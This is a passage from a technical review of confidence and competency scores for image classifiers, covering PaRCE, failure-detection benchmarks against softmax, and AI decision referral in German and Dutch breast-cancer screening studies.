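Here p(c) is the softmax probability of class c, ĉ is the class the classifier chose, ℓ(X) is the image's reconstruction error, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. The expression in square brackets is the estimated familiarity of the image if its true class is c. It equals one half when the error is 2μ_c + zσ_c, and raising z reduces the penalty for large errors.

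### A worked example

Suppose the softmax score is 0.9, z is 0, and every class has a mean error of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The familiarity is then the same for every class, so the PaRCE score is 0.9 times the familiarity.

| Reconstruction error | Standard deviations above the mean | Familiarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.030 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
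| 0.036 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.040 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.045 | 6.25 | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| 0.050 | 7.5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

In the row for 0.045, (0.045 − 0.04)/0.004 is 1.25. About 89.4% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.25, so the familiarity is 0.106 and the score is 0.095.

The score barely changes until an image's error is unusually high, then drops sharply. Only about 0.6% of familiar images would have an error above 0.030, but an error of 0.030 lowers the score by just 0.01. Most of the drop occurs as the error rises from 0.036 to 0.045.

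The familiarity figure is hard to interpret as a probability because the formula leaves out how common unfamiliar images are and what errors they tend to produce. Both are needed to calculate the chance that an image is unfamiliar. A robot on an empty plain and one in a busy camp would get the same score for the same softmax probabilities and reconstruction error, although the second is much more likely to be looking at something new.

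The two factors give a basic explanation of a low score, which a user cannot get from the final score alone. At an error of 0.045, the softmax score is still 0.90 but the familiarity is 0.11, so the final score of 0.095 is low because the image is unfamiliar, not because two classes are almost equally likely.

### Choosing z

In the first version of PaRCE, Pohland and Tomlin set z to about 1.64, based on a fixed 95% level. They later chose z so that the average score on the held-out images matched the classifier's accuracy on them as closely as possible. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025), they say the resulting score "directly reflects the prediction accuracy" of the classifier.

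Even when the average score matches the classifier's overall accuracy, an individual score may not match the accuracy of the predictions that receive it. Suppose 90 of 100 predictions are right, and PaRCE gives 50 of them a score of 1.0 and the other 50 a score of 0.8. The average score is 0.90, which matches the accuracy. But the classifier might have got 45 right in each group, and then the scores would not help find mistakes. It might even have got 40 right in the higher-scoring group and all 50 in the other. ALICE's level-by-level check would reveal both problems. Calibration at each level matters most when the threshold is set from costs, as in Chow's rule.

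Matching the average can also lower the wrong scores. Suppose the classifier gets 95% of held-out images right but its softmax scores average 0.97. If softmax scores and reconstruction errors are unrelated, z in the worked example would have to fall from 0 to about −2.1 to lower the average PaRCE score to 0.95. An image with an error of 0.030 would then score about 0.59 instead of 0.89. The classifier's overconfidence may be unrelated to unfamiliar images, but the correction lowers only the scores of images that are hard to reconstruct.

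No value of z can correct a classifier's underconfidence. Familiarity is never more than 1, so PaRCE is never higher than the softmax score. Hekler and colleagues found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident, so this could be a problem for them. Applying temperature scaling before calculating PaRCE might help.

The held-out images are all of a familiar kind, so choosing z this way does not test whether scores for unfamiliar images are accurate.

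### Familiarity depends on the classifier's answer

PaRCE weights each class's familiarity by the classifier's own probability for that class, so a confident mistake can give an unfamiliar image a high score. Suppose smooth ground has a mean reconstruction error of 0.02 and bumpy ground 0.04, both with a standard deviation of 0.004, and z is 0. The robot sees an unfamiliar object on smooth ground, and the error is 0.045. If the classifier gives "smooth" a probability of 0.95 and "bumpy" 0.05, the score is 0.14, a clear warning. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is 0.91, because an error of 0.045 is normal for bumpy ground.

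The formula also assumes that the true class is one of the classes the classifier can predict. This is false for a new class, such as a road sign with a speed limit that was not in the training data. The familiarity estimate then relies entirely on probabilities for the old classes.

### Tests with unfamiliar images

Pohland and Tomlin tested PaRCE on three sets of images, each with a familiar part for training and an unfamiliar part that they identified by hand.

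Pohland and Tomlin explain that the lunar images come from a virtual moon that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The classifier learns to recognise types of ground, such as smooth terrain, bumpy terrain and crater interiors, from images of an uninhabited moon. The unfamiliar images also contain astronauts and human-made structures.

The road-sign classifier distinguishes seven German speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h, and the unfamiliar images show 20 km/h signs. The difference is subtle because the 2 looks much like the 3 on a 30 km/h sign. The park classifier learns from images of forest and grass, and the unfamiliar images show the area around a pavilion.

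Pohland and Tomlin first compared PaRCE with twelve other scores on the lunar images. The table gives the AUROC for PaRCE and four of the others. The last column shows the share of correct predictions that would be flagged by mistake at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Correct vs misclassified | Correct vs unfamiliar | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.76 | 100% |
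| Group of networks | 0.93 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.81 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.87 | 37% |
| PaRCE | 0.88 | 0.99 | 8% |

PaRCE was by far the best at separating correct predictions from unfamiliar images. Softmax often gave unfamiliar images the highest possible score, so no useful threshold could catch 95% of them. But PaRCE was slightly worse than softmax at finding mistakes on familiar images. It took 0.03 seconds per image, compared with 0.0001 for softmax, and it requires training the autoencoder.

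In the same test, PaRCE has a reported AUROC of 0.99 for separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones, but this figure is doubtful because two other reported results contradict each other. PaRCE reportedly flags 95% of unfamiliar images and only 8% of misclassified ones at the same threshold, a difference of 87 percentage points, but the largest difference reported between the two groups at any threshold is 70 points.

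A later comparison with eleven other scores gave almost the same lunar results. PaRCE separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.99 and from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Softmax again had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.91, respectively.

PaRCE had a much larger weakness on the park images. Its AUROC for separating correct predictions from misclassified ones was only 0.58, not far above guessing, while temperature scaling reached 0.87. PaRCE still scored 0.98 at separating correct predictions from predictions on unfamiliar images, but nearest neighbours scored almost the same, at 0.97.

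Multiplying by familiarity probably caused the poor result by changing the order of the predictions. Softmax already ranks many mistakes below correct answers. If a familiar park scene is hard to reconstruct but easy to classify, PaRCE lowers its score and may put it below a mistake on a simpler scene. A system could avoid this by keeping the two factors separate, using softmax to find predictions where the top classes score close together and reconstruction error to find unfamiliar images.

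A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image. If an astronaut is standing on smooth ground, "smooth terrain" is still a correct description of the ground. A 20 km/h sign, however, always leads to a mistake, because the correct label is not among the classifier's classes. An AUROC of 0.99 for unfamiliar images therefore shows that PaRCE is good at detecting novelty, which is only part of estimating competency. A low score for the astronaut image may still be sensible for a robot, because the robot could identify the ground correctly and still hit the astronaut.

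### A robot that reacts to the score

Pohland and Tomlin also used the whole-image score to control a simulated lunar vehicle. Whenever the score fell below 0.8, the vehicle backed up slightly and turned. They ran ten trials in each of five situations, such as driving around an astronaut or between two sets of ladders.

Without the score, the vehicle hit something in 70% of trials and reached its goal in time in 62%, sometimes doing both in the same trial. With the score, collisions fell to 4% of trials, but the vehicle reached its goal in time in only 10% and ran out of time in the other 90%.

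The vehicle had a problem with too many refusals, as the Thai eye clinics did. The score showed that something in view was unfamiliar but not where it was, so the vehicle turned away even when there was a clear path past the obstacle. Scoring separate regions of the image largely solved this problem.

### Tests with altered images

Changes that affect a whole image, such as poor lighting, can also make it difficult to classify. To test this, Pohland and Tomlin altered familiar images by changing their brightness, contrast or saturation, adding noise, or pixelating them. They grouped the alterations by the classifier's accuracy on them: high (at least 90%), medium (50% to 90%) and low (less than 50%). The table shows how well the scores separated images with high-accuracy alterations from images with low-accuracy ones, measured by AUROC.

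| Images | Softmax | Best of the other scores | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Road signs | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Park | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

PaRCE did best on all three sets. Its lead was wide on the lunar and park images, where softmax stayed close to its maximum for most images no matter how inaccurate the classifier was. This is probably PaRCE's most useful result, because it relates the score to accuracy and not just to novelty.

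PaRCE was less successful at separating medium from low accuracy on the park images, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.60 for the best other score. A system using PaRCE to catch 95% of the images with low-accuracy alterations would also wrongly flag 68% to 77% of those with high-accuracy alterations, depending on the image set.

These figures describe groups of images, not individual predictions. If the classifier gets 40% of heavily pixelated images right, the test still labels all of them low-accuracy, including the ones it got right. A score could therefore do well on this test by detecting pixelation, even if it doesn't separate the pixelated images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

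Pohland and Tomlin also tried blurring and sharpening the images, but left both out of the comparison because these changes often had little effect on accuracy. The results therefore give little indication of how PaRCE would perform on blurred medical photographs.

### How far the results apply

All three image sets relate to navigation, and Pohland and Tomlin chose both the images and the alterations. Their motive was reasonable, because most standard collections for this kind of test show animals, objects or industrial defects and are of little use for outdoor robots. But the sets are narrow. One is a simulation, another comes from a single park, and the third contains road signs from *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, which has only 900 photographs of traffic scenes, each with at most six signs. Pohland and Tomlin recommend testing PaRCE in other fields, including medical imaging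 and industrial inspection.

Pohland and Tomlin also left out of their comparison existing methods that detect unfamiliar images by reconstruction error, because they found that these methods used a lot of memory. The omission matters because PaRCE's advantage on unfamiliar images probably comes mostly from its autoencoder. Ranking the same images by the autoencoder's error alone would show how much the rest of the formula adds.

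## A benchmark of whether newer scores beat plain softmax confidence

PaRCE detected unfamiliar images much better than softmax, but it was worse at finding mistakes on familiar ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already found similar limits in other alternatives to softmax. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, they compared scores on six image datasets, and none consistently beat softmax across the kinds of failure likely in practice.

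Researchers still disagree about what follows from this. Some argue that improving the classifier helps more than improving the score, while others argue that softmax fails on inputs unlike the training data, where a warning matters most. The choice of test images largely determines which side looks right.

### Four fields with four kinds of test

Researchers in four fields were developing scores to catch classifiers' mistakes, but each field had its own tests:

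- Misclassification detection used AUROC, which can mislead when a method changes the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier worse may add obvious mistakes, which raise its AUROC.
- Uncertainty quantification used measures that combine calibration with ranking. These work only for probabilities, so they exclude distances and many other scores.
- Out-of-distribution detection measured how well a score separates familiar images from images of new classes, whether or not the classifier was right.
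- Selective classification measured risk and coverage, but almost always on familiar images.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that tells apes from bears. Given an image of a kind of ape that was missing from its training data, the classifier may still correctly label it "ape". A test of out-of-distribution detection would favor a score that rejects this correct prediction and accepts one where the classifier mislabeled a bear as an ape, as long as the training data included that kind of bear.

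### What the benchmark measured

The benchmark used ordinary test images and three other kinds. Some were corrupted with 15 types of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Others showed familiar classes in a new form, such as tissue slides from another hospital. The rest showed new classes, ranging from similar kinds of photographs to house numbers.

Jaeger and colleagues chose the area under the risk-coverage curve as their main measure because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well a confidence score identifies its mistakes. As an example, they compare ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the classifier, runs it 50 times and averages the softmax outputs. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,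 but dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the area under the curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, was 6.7% with dropout and 7.3% with ConfidNet.

Jaeger later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, which proposes a different area. The new area divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. Among ten predictions, a mistake in first place then adds 0.10 to the area instead of 0.29, while a mistake in last place still adds 0.01. On the benchmark's own data, the new area changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six image collections. In one case, the old area had ranked a method above a rival with higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, because the rival made a few very confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Small differences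 in the original results therefore deserve little weight.

### No score won everywhere

The table compares softmax with the Mahalanobis distance, which ALICE also uses, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are selective risks averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
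| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small web photographs | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. The risks in the last three rows are high partly because every prediction on a new class is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues also excluded mistakes on familiar images from those rows, so a score could do well there even if it cannot find such mistakes.

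Some newer scores beat softmax on particular collections. With a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, ConfidNet lowered the average risk on familiar tissue slides from 1.0% to 0.5%, but raised it on familiar wildlife photographs from 6.2% to 14.3%.

The benchmark's conclusion in favour of softmax also covers the version averaged with dropout. This version often beat a single run, but it is not a safe replacement for plain softmax. With the convolutional network, dropout reduced the average risk on the wildlife photographs from 6.2% to 5.3%. With the vision transformer, it raised the risk on slides from another hospital from 6.3% to 30.4%.

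The benchmark also included measures meant to separate doubt about the data from doubt about the model. The measure of model doubt had no advantage on new classes, although it should have had one.

### Rounding errors in softmax

Part of softmax's poor reputation may come from rounding. Computers usually store softmax scores in 32 bits, which cannot represent values between about 0.99999994 and 1. With two classes, raw-score leads of 18 and 25 both give a softmax score of exactly 1, so the two predictions tie even though the second is more confident.

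On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found this kind of rounding in 82% of the vision transformer's predictions. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of softmax from 0.86 to 0.95 and cut the average selective risk from 0.35% to 0.10%. With 16 bits, the AUROC was only 0.69. Rounding made little difference to the convolutional networks, which were less confident.

They recommend converting the raw scores to 64 bits before applying softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. Otherwise, a new score may appear to beat softmax only because of rounding. This might explain part of PaRCE's advantage on the lunar images, where softmax gave many unfamiliar images the highest possible score.

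### The medical benchmark

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, similarly found that no score consistently beat softmax in a test of nine scores on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retinal photographs.

One benchmark used AUROC instead of risk-coverage curves because those curves also depend on the classifier's accuracy. The other used risk-coverage curves, and their results still agreed, so the finding probably does not depend on the measure.

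Bernhardt and colleagues also trained their main classifiers with the same dropout settings. Some earlier studies had compared new methods with a softmax classifier trained without dropout, so part of the reported improvement may have come from the training rather than the score.

One of the nine scores, TrustScore, shows why results vary between datasets. It compares an image's distance from the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance from the nearest training image of any other class. It did well on some datasets but significantly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. On those two datasets, the classifier's internal features did not separate the classes well, so distances between features did not reliably indicate whether a prediction was correct.

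Softmax confidence was hard to beat, but it did not catch mistakes reliably. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, yet on most of them a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions still missed a large share of the mistakes. The study covered only images of the kind each classifier was built for, so it cannot show how well the scores work on unfamiliar ones.

### The case for a better classifier

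In the first benchmark, changing the classifier often helped more than changing the score. On CIFAR-100, replacing a small convolutional network with a vision transformer raised accuracy from 73% to 92% and, with softmax as the score, cut the average selective risk from 7.7% to 1.4%. AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.90, so most of the improvement came from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

At 73% accuracy, even a perfect score, which would rank every mistake last, would leave an average risk of about 3.9%, nearly three times the transformer's risk with plain softmax. The comparison favours the transformer, which was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. On the wildlife photographs, the transformer did worse than the convolutional network.

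Rabanser and Papernot explain why classifiers fall short of the accuracy a perfect ranking would give. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and keeps 90% of its predictions. A perfect ranking would discard only wrong predictions, so 80 of every 90 kept would be right, or 89%. If only 85% are right, the gap is four percentage points. They show that five things can widen this gap: ambiguous data, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking, too little test data, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the inputs. A new score mainly improves the ranking, while a stronger classifier can reduce the error from an overly simple model and often improves the ranking as well.

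A small experiment with Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, showed the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. The model with 12 billion parameters had higher accuracy than the one with 4 billion (75% versus 60%) and a smaller average gap (8.2 points versus 10.7). For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the quarter with the least reliable answers. Ambiguity probably explains much of this difference, although the questions in the latter group may also have been harder.

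Averaging several networks reduced the gap most in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve AUROC. The results may differ because the average gap still depends partly on accuracy, which averaging the networks tends to improve.

### When another score can do better

In theory, a better score than softmax confidence often exists. Mao describes a 2016 result by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who showed that rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold is generally not optimal unless the classifier is the ideal (Bayes) classifier. Chow's rule is optimal because it uses the true class probabilities, which a trained network only estimates.

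Suppose a classifier gives sharp photographs a score of 0.70 and is right on 95% of them, but gives blurred ones 0.80 and is right on only 60%. Any score threshold that rejects the blurred photographs also rejects the sharp ones. A separate rule based on the image itself could reject only the blurred ones.

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a classifier's internal features contain information about its mistakes that softmax confidence leaves out. They trained a small network to predict the mistakes from those features. It did little better than the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but much better on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 196 car models. A developer could run this test before adopting a new score. But the extra information may be hard to use. ConfidNet, which relies on a similar idea, did not beat softmax on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 benchmark.

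Another approach is to check whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six changes, including a two-degree rotation and a slight blur, and recorded how often the predicted label changed and how far the confidence moved. For convolutional networks on unaltered test images, the resulting score had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

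Their explanation starts with the top class's lead over the second. If the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, a change to the image must close a lead of 2 before the label can change. Predictions with small leads change easily, but softmax already tends to give them low confidence. Among predictions with the same lead, how far the raw scores moved was almost useless for finding mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.515.

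The check was much more useful on images that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. When the alterations were very slight, it separated normal images from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because altered images tended to get higher confidence than normal ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then fools the classifier less often. The check also had an advantage on noisy images, but not on images changed in other ways.

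### Can a classifier recognise what it has never seen?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to detect new ones. Jaeger and colleagues objected that detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues go further, arguing that the usual methods do not reliably detect unfamiliar images either.

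Softmax confidence measures how clearly a classifier favours one familiar class over the others. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. It may also give low confidence to an ordinary photograph that shows both animals. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, softmax and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

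Distance scores have a different weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two were almost the same.

Larger models reduce this problem but do not remove it. The largest model they tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge set of internet images. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a detector on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real system would not have. On a difficult set of new classes, even this detector had an AUROC below 0.95, and the standard scores did worse. The detector could only draw a straight boundary between the two groups, so a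 more flexible one might do better.

The obvious remedies also have drawbacks. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of unrelated images improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of familiar classes. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the training examples resembled the new images.

A separate model of familiar data doesn't rely on the classifier's features, but it can flag familiar inputs just because they are rare. Suppose familiar measurements cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data would flag −3, although a value that low is far more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar inputs well requires some information about what they look like, which PaRCE also lacks.

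### How the mix of test cases decides the winner

Two papers from November 2026 reached opposite results because they tested different things. *ShiftGuard* (2026) used only clean, familiar images, and confidence scores matched or beat scores that included distance on every ranking measure. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults from time-series data. When operating conditions differed from those in training, classifier confidence detected the change with an AUROC of 0.528, compared with 0.666 for a distance score. The distance score was clearly better but still not good, and a change in conditions does not always cause a mistake.

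The proportion of unfamiliar inputs matters as much as their type. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 images and gets 5% of the familiar ones wrong. If 1% of the images belong to new classes, it makes 495 mistakes on familiar images and 100 on new ones, so a score that finds ordinary mistakes is more useful. If half belong to new classes, as they might in a laboratory test, it makes 250 mistakes on familiar images and 5,000 on new ones. A score that detects new classes then looks far better, even if it finds hardly any ordinary mistakes. Such a score may be worth having even when new classes are rare, if mistakes on them are much more dangerous.

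Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues added softmax and the Mahalanobis distance together, which helped some networks detect images of textures but gave no clear advantage on two other sets. In *ShiftGuard*, the combined score also needed more labelled data. It could not guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 250 labelled images for choosing the threshold, and although 500 were enough, it then kept substantially fewer predictions than confidence scores did.

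## Breast screening in which the AI decides only confident cases

In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. A classifier could take over some of this reading if it is reliable when confident, even if it is less accurate than a radiologist overall. Leaving the doubtful examinations to radiologists adds little work, because they would have read them anyway. In the Thai eye clinics, by contrast, a refused photograph could mean a day's travel for the patient.

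### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, called this division of work "decision referral". Their classifier gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and two thresholds divide the scores into three groups:

- **Confidently normal:** below the lower threshold, the software fills in a normal report.
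- **Confidently suspicious:** above the upper threshold, the software shows nothing at first, but warns any radiologist who judges the examination normal. This warning is called the safety net.
- **Doubtful:** between the thresholds, a radiologist reads the examination without an AI opinion, because an unreliable suggestion could mislead.

Confidence here depends only on how close the score is to 0 or 1, so the method is about as simple as using softmax.

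Leibig and colleagues simulated the scheme on past examinations from the German screening programme. The table shows results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that supplied no images for developing the classifier.

| Reader | Cancers caught | Normal examinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

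The AI was worse than a radiologist on the whole set but better on the examinations where it was confident, so letting it decide those and leaving the rest to a radiologist worked better than using either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations as normal. Its AUROC for telling cancers from normal examinations was 0.982 on the confident cases and 0.951 on all examinations. Some of that difference is automatic, because leaving out the middle scores removes the examinations where the two groups overlap most. The comparison with radiologists on the same confident cases is therefore better evidence of the AI's accuracy on them.

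The choice of thresholds affects both workload and accuracy. One setting cleared 73.8% of examinations automatically but caught 86.8% of cancers, slightly fewer than a radiologist. Another caught 93.3% of cancers but cleared only 44.5% of examinations and raised more false alarms than a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds based on overall accuracy on separate data. CoDoC, a later system also tested on mammograms, instead learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to rely on the clinician.

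The simulation included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so it could not measure how many cancers they had missed or whether the AI would have found them. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

The PRAIM study tested Vara's software in routine screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

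For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer, which showed the AI's flags, or their usual software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer. This gave an AI group of 260,739 women and a control group of 201,079. Both radiologists used the viewer for 107,769 women in the AI group.

PRAIM was more cautious than full decision referral because radiologists still read every examination. A "normal" tag appeared in the list of waiting examinations, before the radiologist opened the images. If the safety net was triggered, it appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, marking the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Vara had used earlier data to set the thresholds so that the AI would tag about 60% of examinations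 as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%.

Doubtful examinations had no flag or explanation. But a radiologist who saw no "normal" tag could infer that the AI had not confidently cleared the examination, so the reading was not completely independent of the AI.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the women recalled, 17.9% in the AI group and 14.9% in the control group had cancer.

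The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which do not always become invasive. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and detection of invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2, though the second increase could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to check whether finding more cancers at screening means that fewer appear later.

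### Radiologists who switched software

Radiologists could choose their software, which distorted the comparison. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because annotations from different viewers did not display well together at consensus conferences and because, for part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images of an examination at once. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, where the software calculated the tags but did not show them to radiologists during reading. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

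Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated each examination's chance of being in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then weighted each examination by its chance of being in the other group.

Suppose two radiologists use the viewer for 900 of 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 300 of 1,000 untagged ones. The 900 tagged examinations read with the viewer get a weight of 0.1 each, and the 100 read without it get 0.9, so each set counts as 90 examinations. The 300 untagged examinations read with the viewer get a weight of 0.7 each, and the 700 read without it get 0.3, so each set counts as 210. After weighting, the examinations read with the viewer and those read without it have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations.

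| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the AI's apparent advantage in detection and removed a large disadvantage in recalls. The extra "normal" tags cannot explain the AI group's high unadjusted recall rate, since they should have lowered it. More likely, radiologists who recall more women also used the viewer more.

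The findings therefore depend heavily on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues chose it after discovering the problem, by testing several methods on simulated data. They repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. A randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

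### What happened to the flagged examinations

Across both groups, the AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, or 56.7%. The table follows the flags in the AI group.

| Stage | Tagged normal | Safety net |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 154,891 | 3,959 |
| Warning shown to a radiologist | – | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | – | 1,077 |
| Sent to a consensus conference despite the tag | 8,032 | – |
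| Woman recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 20 | 204 |

The 20 cancers amount to 0.13 per 1,000 tagged examinations. The true error rate is at least that high and may be higher, because radiologists may have missed other cancers in these examinations.

A "normal" tag might also make radiologists less careful, but the evidence is inconclusive. Radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the control group, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. But these rates are based on only 45 cancers in total, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8).

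The radiologist using the viewer had already found the examination suspicious in 1,726 of the 3,959 safety-net cases, so no warning was needed. Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim may be too strong for cases where only one of the two radiologists saw the warning, because the other could still have sent the case to a consensus conference. Only follow-up can show whether each of the 1,156 rejected warnings was a false alarm or pointed to a cancer that the radiologists missed.

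The marked area on the image gave radiologists something specific to check. PRAIM did not compare warnings with and without the marked area, so its contribution is unknown.

### Reading time and unread examinations

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds for one with no flag and 99 seconds for a safety-net case. The mean was 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for those without the tag. These times do not show how much time the AI saved, because the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, and clearly normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway.

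Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. In unadjusted numbers, the programme would have avoided 1,905 recalls and missed 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls avoided.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. But cancer would be more than twice as common in those examinations, at about 16 per 1,000 instead of 6.4, which might make radiologists more suspicious.

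### The Dutch study: entropy as a measure of doubt

Sarah Verboom's team in the Netherlands tested a scheme in which the AI would decide some cases alone, including some recalls. The Radiological Society of North America describes the study in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The team set the scheme's thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht and tested the scheme on the other half.

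The AI gave each examination a probability-of-malignancy score and a separate measure of doubt. The best measure was the entropy of the average probability that the most suspicious area was malignant. For a probability p, entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. If the entropy was above a threshold, two radiologists would read the examination as usual. Otherwise, the AI's score alone would decide whether to recall the woman.

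The earlier study *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared entropy with the variation between outputs when parts of the network are randomly skipped. The two measures worked about equally well. On the half of suspicious areas that each measure rated most certain, the network caught 97.1% of malignant areas with entropy and 96.9% with variation, compared with 92.1% across all areas.

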